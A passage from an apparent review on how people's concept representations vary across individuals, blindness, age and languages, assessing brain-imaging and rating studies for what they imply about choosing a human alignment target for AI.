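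### Individual differences in brain activity

Brain recordings can show differences without anyone having to choose a basis for comparison, though they are noisier than questionnaires. Charest and colleagues showed each participant photographs from that participant's own life mixed with photographs of unfamiliar things, and found individual geometries that were stable across two days of scanning. The geometries were individual both in inferior temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, and in early visual cortex, which handles simpler features such as edges. Differences in early visual cortex are unlikely to reflect differences in concepts, so an individual geometry is weak evidence that a person's concepts differ unless it relates to something the person thinks or does.

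Charest and colleagues therefore tested whether what was unique to one person's geometry predicted what was unique in that person's similarity judgements. In inferior temporal cortex it did, when the objects were personally meaningful. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's announcement of the result, *Do you see what I see* (2014), omits this condition. The condition matters because an alignment target would mostly cover things that everybody knows, such as dogs in general, and not one participant's own dog. Some evidence about such widely known things comes from *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, which reports a link between brain patterns and people's own judgements for different objects within the same category.

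Brains can also seem to differ more than they do because similar responses occur in different places in each brain. Colón and Rogers (2026), in *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, trained a program to tell from a brain scan whether someone was looking at a face, a place or an object. When trained on the same person's scans, it was right 65.5 per cent of the time on a scan taken several weeks later. When trained on other people's scans, it was right 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Colón and Rogers take this as a sign that people's brains organise representations differently. But they matched voxels between people by anatomical position, which loses much of the fine correspondence between brains, and this may explain most of the drop.

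Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, first removed differences in placement from recordings of 42 people who had each watched four short films. For every pair of people, they used three of the films to rotate the two sets of responses into common dimensions, ordered from the strongest shared signal to the weakest. They then measured how closely the two people's responses to the fourth film rose and fell together along each dimension. From these measurements they made tables of which viewers resembled which, with separate tables for the odd-numbered and even-numbered films.

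The two sets of tables correlated along more than a hundred dimensions, so the differences between viewers carried over from one film to another. Strong and weak dimensions also gave different tables, so two people could be alike in the broad pattern of their responses but differ in the finer patterns. A common space that keeps only a few dozen features would lose some of these differences even if they were perfectly stable.

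Participants described each film from memory after watching it, and Han and Bonner used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were in meaning. Pairs with more similar brain responses gave more similar descriptions. After the researchers controlled for voxel-by-voxel similarity, this link also held for the finer dimensions in the higher visual and parietal regions but not in early visual cortex, as one would expect if the finer differences in the higher regions reflect how people interpret what they see.

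The study doesn't fully exclude a less interesting explanation, that viewers differed in how attentive they were. The measure of resemblance grows with the strength of each person's signal, so attentive viewers could appear to resemble everybody, in every film. They could also give fuller and more similar descriptions afterwards. Han and Bonner corrected for head movement but, as far as they report, not for attention. They also leave open what the dimensions represent.

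*Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant, 2025) provides more information about content, because it starts from the meanings of words. Twenty-four people listened to about two hours of stories in the scanner. For each person, an encoding model predicted the activity of every voxel from the words being spoken, and its weights show which of hundreds of concepts the voxel responds to. The researchers then used optimal transport to compare each person's whole collection of voxels with everyone else's. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who published an open review of the work, understands the method as treating a voxel as unusual if its weights have to change a lot to fit the group's collection.

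People differed most in brain regions that represent social information. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern in *Individual differences in the neural architecture in semantic processing*. During story comprehension, activity varied more between their 97 participants in higher-level regions than in regions closer to the senses. But they measured how strongly each region responds, and people could differ in that while organising concepts identically.

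In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase calls the study "a very important milestone" but notes that it does not link the brain differences to anything people say or do. Nastase adds that the researchers need to show that weights estimated from one half of a person's stories match those from the other half, since otherwise some of the apparent individuality could be error in the estimates. Noisier data might also make a person appear to have different concepts, because the researchers scaled each voxel's weights by how well the model predicted its activity. Nastase suggests repeating the analysis with a cruder model, such as one based on speech sounds, to see whether the differences shrink as they should.

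The researchers say that the differences "may reflect" traits unique to each person. The Gallant Lab's *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025) omits the "may" in a summary, which overstates the evidence. Of these studies, those by Charest and colleagues and by Han and Bonner come closest to showing differences in how people understand things, because both connect brain activity to behaviour.

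### A difference with a known cause

It is hard to say why two people's concepts differ, because their experiences differ in so many ways. Blindness from birth is an exception, because it removes one large source of experience. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling*, reanalysed judgements by 24 blind and 20 sighted people of how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning. The 119 verbs fell into seven groups, including verbs for looking, touching, moving, giving off light (such as "sparkle") and gaining knowledge (such as "learn").

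Bao and Hasson described each verb with GloVe, an older language model that represents a word by 300 numbers learned from text. For each group of people and type of verb, they searched for the subset of those numbers that best reproduced the group's similarity judgements. If the best subset differs between blind and sighted people, the two groups are presumably drawing on different information. To interpret a subset, Bao and Hasson tested how well it predicted ratings of 534 other words on 65 aspects of meaning, such as how strongly a word relates to vision or emotion.

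For light verbs, the best subset had 55 features for blind people and 94 for sighted people. To compare subsets of different sizes, Bao and Hasson cut the larger one down to its top-ranking features. The overlap for light verbs was then 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about 49 of the 55 features were the same. The overlap was much smaller for verbs of motion and gaining knowledge. Knowledge verbs shared many features with verbs of looking among sighted people (an overlap of 0.42) but almost none among blind people (0.04). This suggests that "examine" and "discover" have a visual side for sighted people. The features selected for the blind group's motion verbs carried more social and cognitive information.

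These differences are less certain than they appear. For knowledge verbs, the best subset had 25 features for blind people and 126 for sighted people, which Bao and Hasson take to mean that blind people draw on less information. But when they repeated the search leaving out one verb at a time, the averages were 74 and 84, so most of the gap disappeared. For motion verbs, the blind group's subset predicted judgements of left-out verbs less well than all 300 features did (0.29 against 0.35). Bao and Hasson also report that blind people have richer social and cognitive associations for sounds such as moaning and whimpering, but the features chosen in that analysis did no better than a random set of the same size.

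A third group, also sighted, had rated the same pairs. For motion verbs, their ratings correlated at 0.75 with those of the other sighted group and at 0.72 with those of the blind group. For light verbs, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.93. Sighted people therefore agreed with blind people about as well as with one another, at least when the ratings were averaged over each group. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* likewise found no difference between blind and sighted participants in how strongly a verb-sensitive region of the left temporal lobe responded to light verbs, or in how well its activity distinguished between types of verb.

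Blindness changes some of what people associate with a word. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted participants rated how strongly they experience various things through each sense, on a scale from 0 to 5. Touch ratings averaged 3.35 among blind participants and 2.74 among sighted participants. Vision ratings did not differ significantly, averaging 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted participants. Two people can therefore know a thing through different senses and still consider it similar to the same other things.

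Blind and sighted people probably judge verbs similarly because they hear similar language. Bao and Hasson mention an earlier analysis by Lewis and colleagues, who found that a language model predicted the verb judgements well and suggested this explanation. In the colour experiments by Kawakita and colleagues, however, colour-blind people arranged reds and greens differently from people with typical colour vision. They were judging colours in front of them, and hearing other people talk can do less to correct those judgements.

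### Do people disagree more about abstract words?

Abstract words, which people learn mainly through talk, are usually thought to have the least uniform meanings, because people can point at a robin to settle what the word means but can't point at justice. But if talk can make up for missing vision, abstract words might instead have the most uniform meanings. Which view is right matters for values, since words such as "fairness" are abstract.

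*Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021) supports the common view. The study used 20 adults and 90 words, which Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90* describes as Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to social, emotional and logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect". Participants rated how the words related in meaning, and also saw or heard them during brain scans. The more abstract a word was, the more people differed in both their ratings and their brain activity.

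Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, argue that such a finding has two possible explanations. Each person might have a stable but personal representation of abstract words, or the representations might be unstable, so that the same person responds differently on different occasions. Only repeated measurements of the same person can distinguish the two.

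Botch and Finn used brain scans of 45 people who had each listened to four spoken stories. They used existing ratings of how abstract or concrete each word was, and modeled how activity across the brain changed with concreteness, controlling for how common and how emotional the words were. They then compared these maps across stories. A person's map of concreteness was similar from story to story and distinct enough from other people's to identify the person. Responses to abstractness varied both between people and within the same person. This suggests that much of the extra disagreement about abstract words comes from variation in each person's own responses, and that the stable differences between people are in their responses to concrete words.

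The maps describe a general property, though, not the meaning of any one word. Two people could respond to concreteness in different parts of the brain and still agree entirely about robins and penguins. Botch and Finn used the shared response model to reduce noise, but then converted the results back into each person's own voxels before comparing them. The differences between people's maps may therefore partly reflect where in the brain each person responds.

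*Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse of Wang and Bi's result, with more abstract nouns evoking more consistent patterns of brain activity across people. The researchers scanned three samples of 44, 44 and 23 people, who rated how familiar they were with a total of 806 nouns. For each noun, they calculated how consistent the spatial pattern of activity was across people, then correlated this consistency with the noun's concreteness. The correlations were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the default mode network, a set of regions often active when people think about meaning or about other people. The result also held across the whole cortex, and after controlling for word frequency, word length and the age at which people learn a word.

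Their explanation is that many abstract words concern social life and emotion, which everyone experiences and which have their own regions in the brain. Abstract words would then be grounded in experience, as concrete words are, but in a different kind of experience.

Part of the conflict may come from measuring different things. Mazurchuk and colleagues measure where a word produces activity, while Wang and Bi's ratings measure how a word relates to other words. The two can come apart. Suppose that one voxel responds strongly to all abstract words in everybody, and a second voxel responds weakly and separates the words from one another:

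| Word | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| justice | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| law | (10, 1.5) | (10, −1) |
| mercy | (10, −1) | (10, 1.5) |

For every word, the two people's patterns look much alike, because the strong voxel dominates. Yet for Person 1 justice lies 0.5 from law and 2 from mercy, while for Person 2 it lies 2 from law and 0.5 from mercy. The correlation between their two sets of distances is about zero. If abstract nouns all activate the same social and emotional regions, they could score as very consistent across people even when people disagree about how the nouns relate. Two people can also have identical distances between words when the words activate different regions in each person's brain.

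This does not resolve the whole dispute, because Wang and Bi found more disagreement about abstract words in brain activity as well as in ratings. The two studies conflict on that point, and Mazurchuk and colleagues used many more words and larger samples. Neither result shows whether a person's response to a given word is stable over time, which was Botch and Finn's concern. Scanning and questioning the same people about the same words on several days would test this.

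An alignment target has to capture the relations between concepts. The direct evidence on how these differ between people is Wang and Bi's ratings, which show more disagreement about abstract words but come from only 20 people. Abstractness can't be the only cause of disagreement, because Marti and colleagues found more variants of concepts of politicians than of animals, even though a politician such as Richard Nixon is as concrete as a finch. A developer therefore can't assume that people agree about whatever they can see or point at.

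## How do concept representations change with age?

A person's concepts also change over a lifetime, so anyone choosing an alignment target has to pick an age as well as a population. Most of the brain evidence comes from measuring how closely the brain responses of infants, children or older people resemble those of young adults.

### Infancy

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake infants at about two months as they looked at pictures, and 65 at a follow-up at about nine months. After discarding recordings with too much head movement, the team had data from 101 infants at the first age and 44 at the second. Seventeen adults provided a comparison. The 36 pictures showed twelve kinds of thing, including cats, trees and shopping carts.

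In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise objects, the two-month-olds' average geometry correlated with the adults' at 0.58 and the nine-month-olds' at 0.65. Some of this small rise may come from better data, since the older infants' geometry was more reliable (0.88 against 0.74). The separation of animals from other things grew much more. After controlling for the size, elongation, colour and compactness of the objects, its correlation with the brain's geometry was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Infants don't show this distinction in their looking behaviour until about ten months. In every age group, the responses to rubber ducks fell among the responses to animals, so even in adults this distinction is not the biological concept of an animal.

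Other regions mature later. In lateral occipital cortex, which responds strongly to objects in adults, the geometries from two halves of the two-month-old group had a correlation of only 0.03, compared with 0.96 in adults, even though the signal was about as good as in early visual cortex. In the ventral region, an AI network trained to recognise objects matched the infants' geometry better than an untrained one did. The features behind that geometry can therefore be learned from images, but O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn them within two months or are born with some of them.

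The team chose these pictures partly because they produced strong and easily separated responses in adults. The study was therefore well suited to finding adult distinctions in infants but could easily miss distinctions that only infants make. The correlations also describe group averages. When the researchers compared the same infants at two and nine months, they found no sign that a child resembled its earlier self more than it resembled other infants. This result does not support the idea that each person has a characteristic geometry from infancy, though ten minutes of scanning may be too little to detect such a resemblance.

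### Childhood

Some of the best evidence on school-age children comes from Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal development of category representations in ventral temporal cortex*. They scanned the same 29 children repeatedly over one to five years, between the ages of 5 and 17, while showing them pictures from ten categories, including faces, limbs, houses and made-up words. They defined a category's distinctiveness as the correlation between response patterns to different pictures of that category, minus the average correlation between that category's patterns and those for other categories. For example, if patterns for two sets of house pictures correlate at 0.6, and patterns for houses and other things correlate at 0.1 on average, the distinctiveness of houses is 0.5.

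In the outer part of the left ventral temporal cortex, the distinctiveness of made-up words rose by about 0.026 a year, or 0.3 over the whole age range. Faces and houses also became more distinct, while limbs became less distinct in the right hemisphere, by 0.018 a year. These changes remained after controlling for signal quality. Children whose brains separated words more clearly also read better, even after controlling for age. Children whose brains separated faces more clearly were also better at recognizing faces, but this link was no longer significant after controlling for age.

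Schooling causes some of this change. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes a trial that randomly assigned five-year-olds to training in reading or spoken language. Responses to text, faces and objects changed differently in the two groups, without a clear trade-off between words and other categories. The decline for limbs may also come from what people look at in daily life. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* cites eye-tracking studies in which children looked more at hands and adults more at text. The adult geometry therefore partly reflects what literate adults look at.

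How adult-like a child's brain appears also depends on the region. In *Protracted Functional and Structural Reorganization of Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Louis, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared 30 children aged 5 to 12 with 30 adults aged 20 to 29. They recorded how strongly each part of a region responded to five categories. The children's and adults' response profiles correlated at 0.94 or more in the ventral temporal cortex of both hemispheres. In the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, the correlation was 0.70 on the left and 0.33 on the right. The high correlations are compatible with Nordt and colleagues' findings, because two profiles can correlate almost perfectly even if the responses are stronger in one group. The children's prefrontal patterns were about as consistent between runs as the adults', so the low correlation reflects a stable organisation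 that differs from the adult one, rather than noise.

Richardson, Lisandrelli and colleagues (2018), in *Development of the social brain from age three to twelve years*, showed a silent animated film lasting under six minutes to 122 children and to 33 adults with a mean age of 25. In the film, a crocodile bites a stork, and a cloud fears that the stork will abandon it. The researchers tracked two networks of brain regions, one that responds to other people's beliefs and feelings and one that responds to their pain and bodily sensations. They then correlated each age group's average response over time with the adults' average.

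| Age | Number of children | Mind network | Body network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 34 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 23 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 8–12 | 34 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Averages over small groups are noisier, which may lower the figures for the youngest children. But the figure was higher for seven-year-olds than for five-year-olds, who were a larger group, and individual children's responses still became more adult-like with age after the researchers controlled for movement. In one scene, the stork puts on protective football gear, which shows that it never meant to leave. This scene strongly activated the mind network in adults, but in three-year-olds it activated the body network. However, the correlations only show when a network responds, not which things it represents as similar.

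Resemblance to adults is also an incomplete measure of a child's brain, because it can miss what children's responses have in common. *Developing, mature, and unique functions of the child's brain* compared 35 children aged 4 to 8 with 23 adults while they watched educational television clips. In several regions, including the left angular gyrus, the children's responses were more similar to each other than the adults' were.

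Behavioural studies test more directly how children organise things. *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* notes that even preschoolers readily group things by kind (a carrot with a tomato) when, for example, they work out what a new word refers to. This calls into question the long-held view that children first group things by theme (a carrot with a rabbit) and only later by kind. *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* describes sorting studies in which four-year-olds often made thematic or idiosyncratic groups, while eight-year-olds placed thematic groups inside groups based on kind. This evidence suggests that children add new ways of organising things without giving up the old ones. Türk, Turini Volonghi and Võ (2026), in *The Development of Object Representations in Children*, likewise found that the similarity judgements of children aged 5 to 10 clearly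 reflected the scenes in which objects occur, as adults' judgements do.

Children's concepts also become more precise with age. *Developmental changes in the precision of visual concept knowledge* reports on a game in which 3,575 children aged 3 to 14 and 211 adults heard a word, such as "swordfish", and chose the matching picture. Accuracy improved gradually with age. When older children made mistakes, they were more likely than younger ones to choose something similar to the right answer. The same project found that as children got older, their errors more closely matched the similarities in CLIP, the picture-and-caption model. CLIP therefore probably fits older children's concepts better than younger children's.

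### Old age

The brain's response patterns to different categories grow more distinct in childhood and often appear to become less distinct in old age, which researchers call neural dedifferentiation. The effect varies between categories. *Top-down attention and Alzheimer's pathology affect cortical selectivity during learning* reports that, among older adults, selectivity fell with age in regions that respond most to places, but not significantly in regions that respond most to faces. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking Memory Decline* describes a study comparing 24 adults with an average age of 22 to 24 with an average age of 69. The older group's brains were less selective for scenes as a category, but not for objects. Their response patterns to individual pictures were less distinct for both scenes and objects.

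Neural distinctiveness can fall because two houses evoke less similar patterns of brain activity, or because a house and a face evoke more similar ones. *Age-Related Neural Dedifferentiation is Driven by Reduced Reliability* (Yang, Simmonite and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, tested both explanations in 60 adults aged 18 to 29 and 156 aged 65 to 87. Patterns within a category were less consistent in the older group, but patterns for different categories were not significantly more alike. When 51 of the older adults returned three to five years later, their patterns within categories had become less consistent, but distinctiveness had not changed significantly.

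These results suggest that older people's brains do not represent houses as more like faces. But random noise could produce the same results, because it shrinks all the correlations by the same factor. If noise halved the correlations in the earlier example, houses would correlate with one another at 0.3 instead of 0.6, and with other things at 0.05 instead of 0.1. Distinctiveness would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, mostly because of lower consistency within the category, even though the person organised things exactly as before.

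Vocabulary and knowledge grow over much of adult life. In *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults*, Wulff, Hills and Mata (2022) asked whether the organisation of this knowledge changes too. In their most detailed study, 36 people aged 18 to 32 and 36 aged 65 to 78 each gave 2,253 similarity ratings, covering every pair of 63 animals plus 300 repeats. The older people rated pairs as less similar on average, especially pairs that were only weakly related. In networks built from their ratings, animals had fewer connections and longer paths between them. Both groups were about equally consistent when they rated the same pair again (correlations of 0.76 for the older and 0.74 for the younger), so carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

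The older people also agreed less with one another, scoring 0.33 on an agreement index against 0.45 for the younger people. To compare two people, the index adds up the smaller of their ratings for every pair of items and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Wulff and colleagues suggest that different experiences accumulate over a lifetime and make people's concepts less alike. If so, an average would describe older people less well than younger ones. But the index also depends on how high the ratings are. Two people who rate a pair at 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.83, while two who rate it at 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.5, although they differ by the same amount. The older group's lower ratings could therefore explain part of the gap. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in how they search memory and compare items rather than in their concepts.

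### Age, generation and artefact

The typical members of those two groups were born 46 years apart. They grew up with different schools, books and media, so they might organise animal concepts differently even if ageing had no effect. A single round of testing can't separate age from generation, because everyone of a given age was born at about the same time. The two are easy to confuse. *Beauty and Wellness in the Semantic Memory of the Beholder* compares what four generations, from Generation Z to baby boomers, associate with words for beauty and wellness, but its prediction that the older generations' networks would be less connected comes from research on ageing.

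Following the same people over time rules out differences between generations as an explanation for change. Nordt and colleagues did this, as did the reading trial and the follow-ups by O'Doherty and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, whereas the studies by Richardson, Louis and Wulff and their colleagues compared different people. But Yang and colleagues followed people for at most about a tenth of the age gap between their two groups. A change too slow to detect in five years could still account for much of the difference between a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old. None of these studies followed anyone from early adulthood into old age. *Using Network Science to Understand the Aging Lexicon* describes a project that maps individuals' word associations in enough detail to make such a study possible, but its first results cover only eight people.

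Even when one person's scans change with age, their concepts may not have changed. Movement in the scanner adds noise, and young children find it hard to keep still. Richardson and colleagues found no change with age in the correlations among face regions or primary visual areas, which suggests that poor data did not cause the changes they saw elsewhere. Changes in blood flow are harder to rule out. *Complex Visual Search in Children and Adolescents* warns that the coupling between neural activity and blood vessels may change with age, in which case the same activity would produce a different signal. The usual check on signal quality measures how steady the signal is, so it can miss such a change.

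Anatomical templates can also mislead. A template built from young adults will probably fit the brains of children and older people less well, and so exaggerate the differences between age groups. O'Doherty and colleagues used infant templates but still took region boundaries from an adult atlas. Behavioural studies avoid all three problems and also find that age groups differ, so artefacts are unlikely to explain all of the differences.

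### Choosing an age for the target

The adults used as the standard in these studies were young, aged 20 to 29 in Louis and colleagues' study and 18 to 39 in Richardson and colleagues'. Most brain data come from people of about this age, so a target built from existing recordings would mainly describe how young adults organise concepts. Someone who contributed data at 25 might no longer match it at 70, but there is too little evidence to say how large the mismatch might be. A developer could record contributors' ages and collect new data from time to time, but would still have to decide which age to follow where concepts differ between ages.

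Researchers often call the adult form of a concept "mature", which makes it sound correct, but that judgement needs reasons, and for some factual concepts there are good ones. Preschoolers tend to equate being alive with moving, so they count some moving objects as alive and some living things that don't move as not alive. Biology shows that they are wrong. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* reviews evidence that people keep the early idea even after they learn the later one. Undergraduates make the same mistakes when they have to answer quickly, and healthy older people also tend to confuse life with self-directed motion. The scientific concept is therefore preferable because biology supports it, not because adults hold it. An alignment target built from hurried adults' answers could even include the childhood error.

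Other differences are not errors. Grouping a rabbit with a carrot is useful for feeding rabbits, and grouping it with a mouse is useful for classifying animals. Similarly, a child is not mistaken about limbs just because their brain separates them more sharply than an adult's does.

Biology provides a standard for judging concepts of "alive". Evaluative concepts have no equivalent, though some changes with age are still plausibly improvements. Richardson and colleagues note that older children are still learning to distinguish degrees of moral blame. An adult who considers whether someone caused harm by accident, through negligence or on purpose is using information that a young child may overlook. This is a reason to prefer the adult's concept of blame, although it depends on the moral view that intentions matter. It doesn't help a developer choose between a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old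 who both understand what happened but disagree about how much blame it deserves. Neither the less distinct patterns in the older person's brain nor their larger vocabulary shows whose judgement is better.

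## How much do concepts differ between languages and cultures?

Age groups within one country mostly share a language, so researchers can ask them about the same words. To compare speakers of different languages, researchers have to rely on translation, and a word and its translation may not mean quite the same thing. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) gives the example of "impressed", which is clearly positive in English, while its Italian translation, "impressionato", is less so. An alignment target built from English speakers' concepts could therefore fit Italian speakers poorly, even where a dictionary lists a direct translation.

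### Word meanings in text

Thompson and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 1,010 everyday meanings across 41 languages, using a dictionary database of northern Eurasia. They used word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. Each language's embeddings were learned separately, from that language's Wikipedia. Researchers can't compare the numbers for an English word directly with those for a French one, for the same reason that they can't match voxels between brains, so Thompson and colleagues compared each word's relations to its neighbours.

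To score "beautiful" against the French "beau", they find the 100 words on the list closest to "beautiful" in English. They translate these neighbours into French and look up how close each translation is to "beau". They then calculate the correlation between the English similarities and the French ones. They repeat the process starting from the neighbours of "beau", and the score is the average of the two correlations.

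The three closest neighbours of "beautiful" are "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). Their French translations have similarities to "beau" of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. For these three words alone, the correlation between the English and French similarities would be only about 0.16. The generally lower French values don't affect the correlation. It is low because the French word for "love" is clearly more similar to "beau" than the other two are, while the three English similarities are evenly spaced.

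These scores need a benchmark because embeddings are imperfect. Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, and the average score was only 0.53. Across languages, words for numbers, times and close relatives scored between 0.49 and 0.84, so they aligned about as well as could be expected. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "water" 0.28, while "branch" and "feather" scored only 0.12. The benchmark itself ranged from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty", so a low score for a single word may reflect unstable embeddings as well as a difference in meaning. Human judgements support the scores only moderately. For 201 pairs of Dutch and English words, the scores correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the translations were, rising to 0.60 for averages over whole domains.

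Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages. Concrete words should align best if words simply labelled things that everyone can see. They suggest that alignment depends instead on how tightly a domain is organised. For example, words for close relatives differ along a few lines such as sex and generation, and a counting system fixes the relation between five and ten in any language that has adopted it. Much of the alignment among the best-aligned words therefore comes from shared inventions such as base-10 counting and the twelve-month calendar.

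Word meanings also aligned better between similar cultures. Thompson and colleagues measured cultural similarity by 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how a society obtains food and arranges marriages. The link remained after they controlled for geographical distance and the languages' shared history. Random errors in the embeddings would not produce this link, but it may partly reflect similar societies having Wikipedias that cover similar topics. The link was strongest for food and drink, time, animals and the body. It was weak and not statistically significant for words about emotion and cognition, so cultural distance is a poor guide to which languages will differ in the meanings of those words.

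### Do languages differ more over abstract words?

Researchers disagree about whether abstract words vary more in meaning than concrete ones, both between individuals and between languages. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues compared 35 languages using embeddings from Wikipedia. They sorted 10,000 words into ten groups from most abstract to most concrete and measured how well the distances between words agreed across languages. Agreement was higher for the more concrete groups (a correlation of 0.82 over the ten groups).

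They found the same pattern (0.78) in 38,500 essays that people from the same language backgrounds had written in English for a language test. These essays avoid the problem of translation. Writers with the same native language still used English words in distinctive ways, though less so when their English was better.

Much of the conflict with Thompson and colleagues probably comes from which words each study compared. Thompson and colleagues related each word only to its 100 nearest neighbours, whereas Lewis and colleagues related it to all the others. Lewis and colleagues also found that relations within a cluster of related words vary less between languages than relations between clusters. For example, two languages might relate "earth" to "sun" similarly but differ in how closely they relate both words to "sacred". If abstract words vary mostly in these distant relations, a method restricted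 to close neighbours would miss that variation. Thompson and colleagues also chose words that are easy to translate, which probably left out many of the most abstract ones.

The correlation of 0.82 that Lewis and colleagues found also describes only ten averages, and individual words can lie far from the trend. When they reran the earlier analysis, they found only a small effect of concreteness, which grew as they added words and comparisons. They call this effect "negative". Taken literally, that would mean abstract words align better, the opposite of their main finding, but they may be referring to variability rather than alignment.

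Both teams find that meanings differ more between more distant cultures, and that even concrete words vary. The odd-one-out data from Hebart and colleagues cover only objects that people can photograph, so a target built from them would leave out abstract words and their distant relations to everything else.

Asking people about their concepts gives more direct evidence than studying how they use words in texts. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), 253 speakers of eight languages rated 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions, such as how strongly each relates to colour, sound, emotion or social life. About 66 per cent of the variation in the ratings was common to all participants, and only about 4 per cent was specific to a language. Most of the remaining 30 per cent presumably comes from differences between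 individuals and inconsistency in their answers. On these dimensions, then, a person's language predicts little about how their ratings differ from everyone else's.

However, the design favours agreement. The concepts come from a standard list of basic vocabulary, and Fu and colleagues chose the dimensions because they expected them to be universal. Nearly everyone will connect "red" with colour more than with sound, and such obvious contrasts increase the shared part of the ratings. The ratings also leave out most of the concepts people use to argue about how to live.

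### One story in three languages

Brain studies have mostly looked for what speakers of different languages share. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). For each listener, they fitted an encoding model to predict brain activity from the numbers that a language model assigned to the words. They used three versions of BERT, an older language model, each trained on only one of the languages.

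They fitted the encoding models on eight of the book's nine sections and tested them on the ninth. A model fitted to an English listener also predicted the responses of the Chinese and French groups, across regions involved in language and in following a story. Predictions were slightly weaker across languages than within them, especially in regions that process speech sounds. Speech sounds alone are unlikely to explain the overlap, because Zada and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which English speakers who knew no Russian listened to a Russian story, and their brain activity matched that of Russian listeners only in auditory cortex.

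Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, compared representational geometries directly. They took 24 sentences from each section of the book and measured the distances between the activity patterns that the sentences evoked. They averaged these distances over the listeners in each language group, then correlated the averages between languages for each small patch of cortex. The correlations were lowest in regions for sensation and movement and highest in association cortex, which combines information from many sources.

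The full project covers 227 people, but this map is based on the same 112 listeners. Most of the others took part in decoding tests, in which a program uses brain activity to identify what someone is hearing. A decoder trained on Chinese listeners was better than an untrained network at identifying which passage of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* a French speaker was hearing. This is independent evidence that some information carries over between languages, but it doesn't test the map.

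Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, tried to separate what languages share from what is particular to each. They used six older language models and the same 112 listeners. In each model, they identified the parameters that matter for all three languages and those that matter mainly for one. They then set the most important 1 per cent of each kind to zero and checked how well the model still predicted the listeners' brain activity.

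Removing shared parameters lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60 per cent on average. But it also severely damaged the models. In one, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged will predict brain activity badly whatever the brain is doing. Cui and colleagues also removed randomly chosen parameters as a control, but accept that this doesn't fully rule out general damage as the explanation.

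Removing parameters specific to one language is more informative, because the models kept working. Their predictions worsened most for native speakers of that language, and removing the English or French parameters affected predictions for both English and French speakers more than for Chinese speakers. However, parameters that matter mainly for French may handle French grammar rather than anything peculiar to French speakers' concepts.

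These three studies agree, but their central results all depend on one set of recordings, so a peculiarity of the book or the listeners would affect all of them. The listeners were young, with average ages between about 20 and 24, and the French group was scanned on a different make of machine.

A translated story also fixes the content in advance. Professional translators had already tried to match the French as closely as possible in Chinese and English. Zada and colleagues point out that this matching and the simple language of a children's book could both reduce the differences between languages. The results show that people can follow the same story in similar ways, but not that a Chinese and a French reader would apply the concept of friendship to the same relationships in their own lives.

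Averaging also removes differences. Zada and colleagues tested their predictions against the average response of each group, and Guo and colleagues built their map from group averages.

### Abstract concepts in English and Mandarin

Vargas and Just (2022), in *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, used single words instead of a story. Nine English speakers and seven Mandarin speakers lay in a scanner and thought about 28 abstract concepts, including "ethics", "gravity", "pride" and "faith". Vargas and Just then trained a program on one language group and tested whether it could identify the concepts from the brain activity of people in the other.

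For each concept, the program ranked all 28 candidates from most to least likely. A score of 1 means that the right answer came first, 0 that it came last, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Across languages, the program averaged 0.65, which puts the right answer between tenth and eleventh place. Within a language, when tested on a person it had not trained on, it scored 0.74 for English and 0.73 for Mandarin, or about eighth place. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from applying the program to a new person, and changing the language adds to it.

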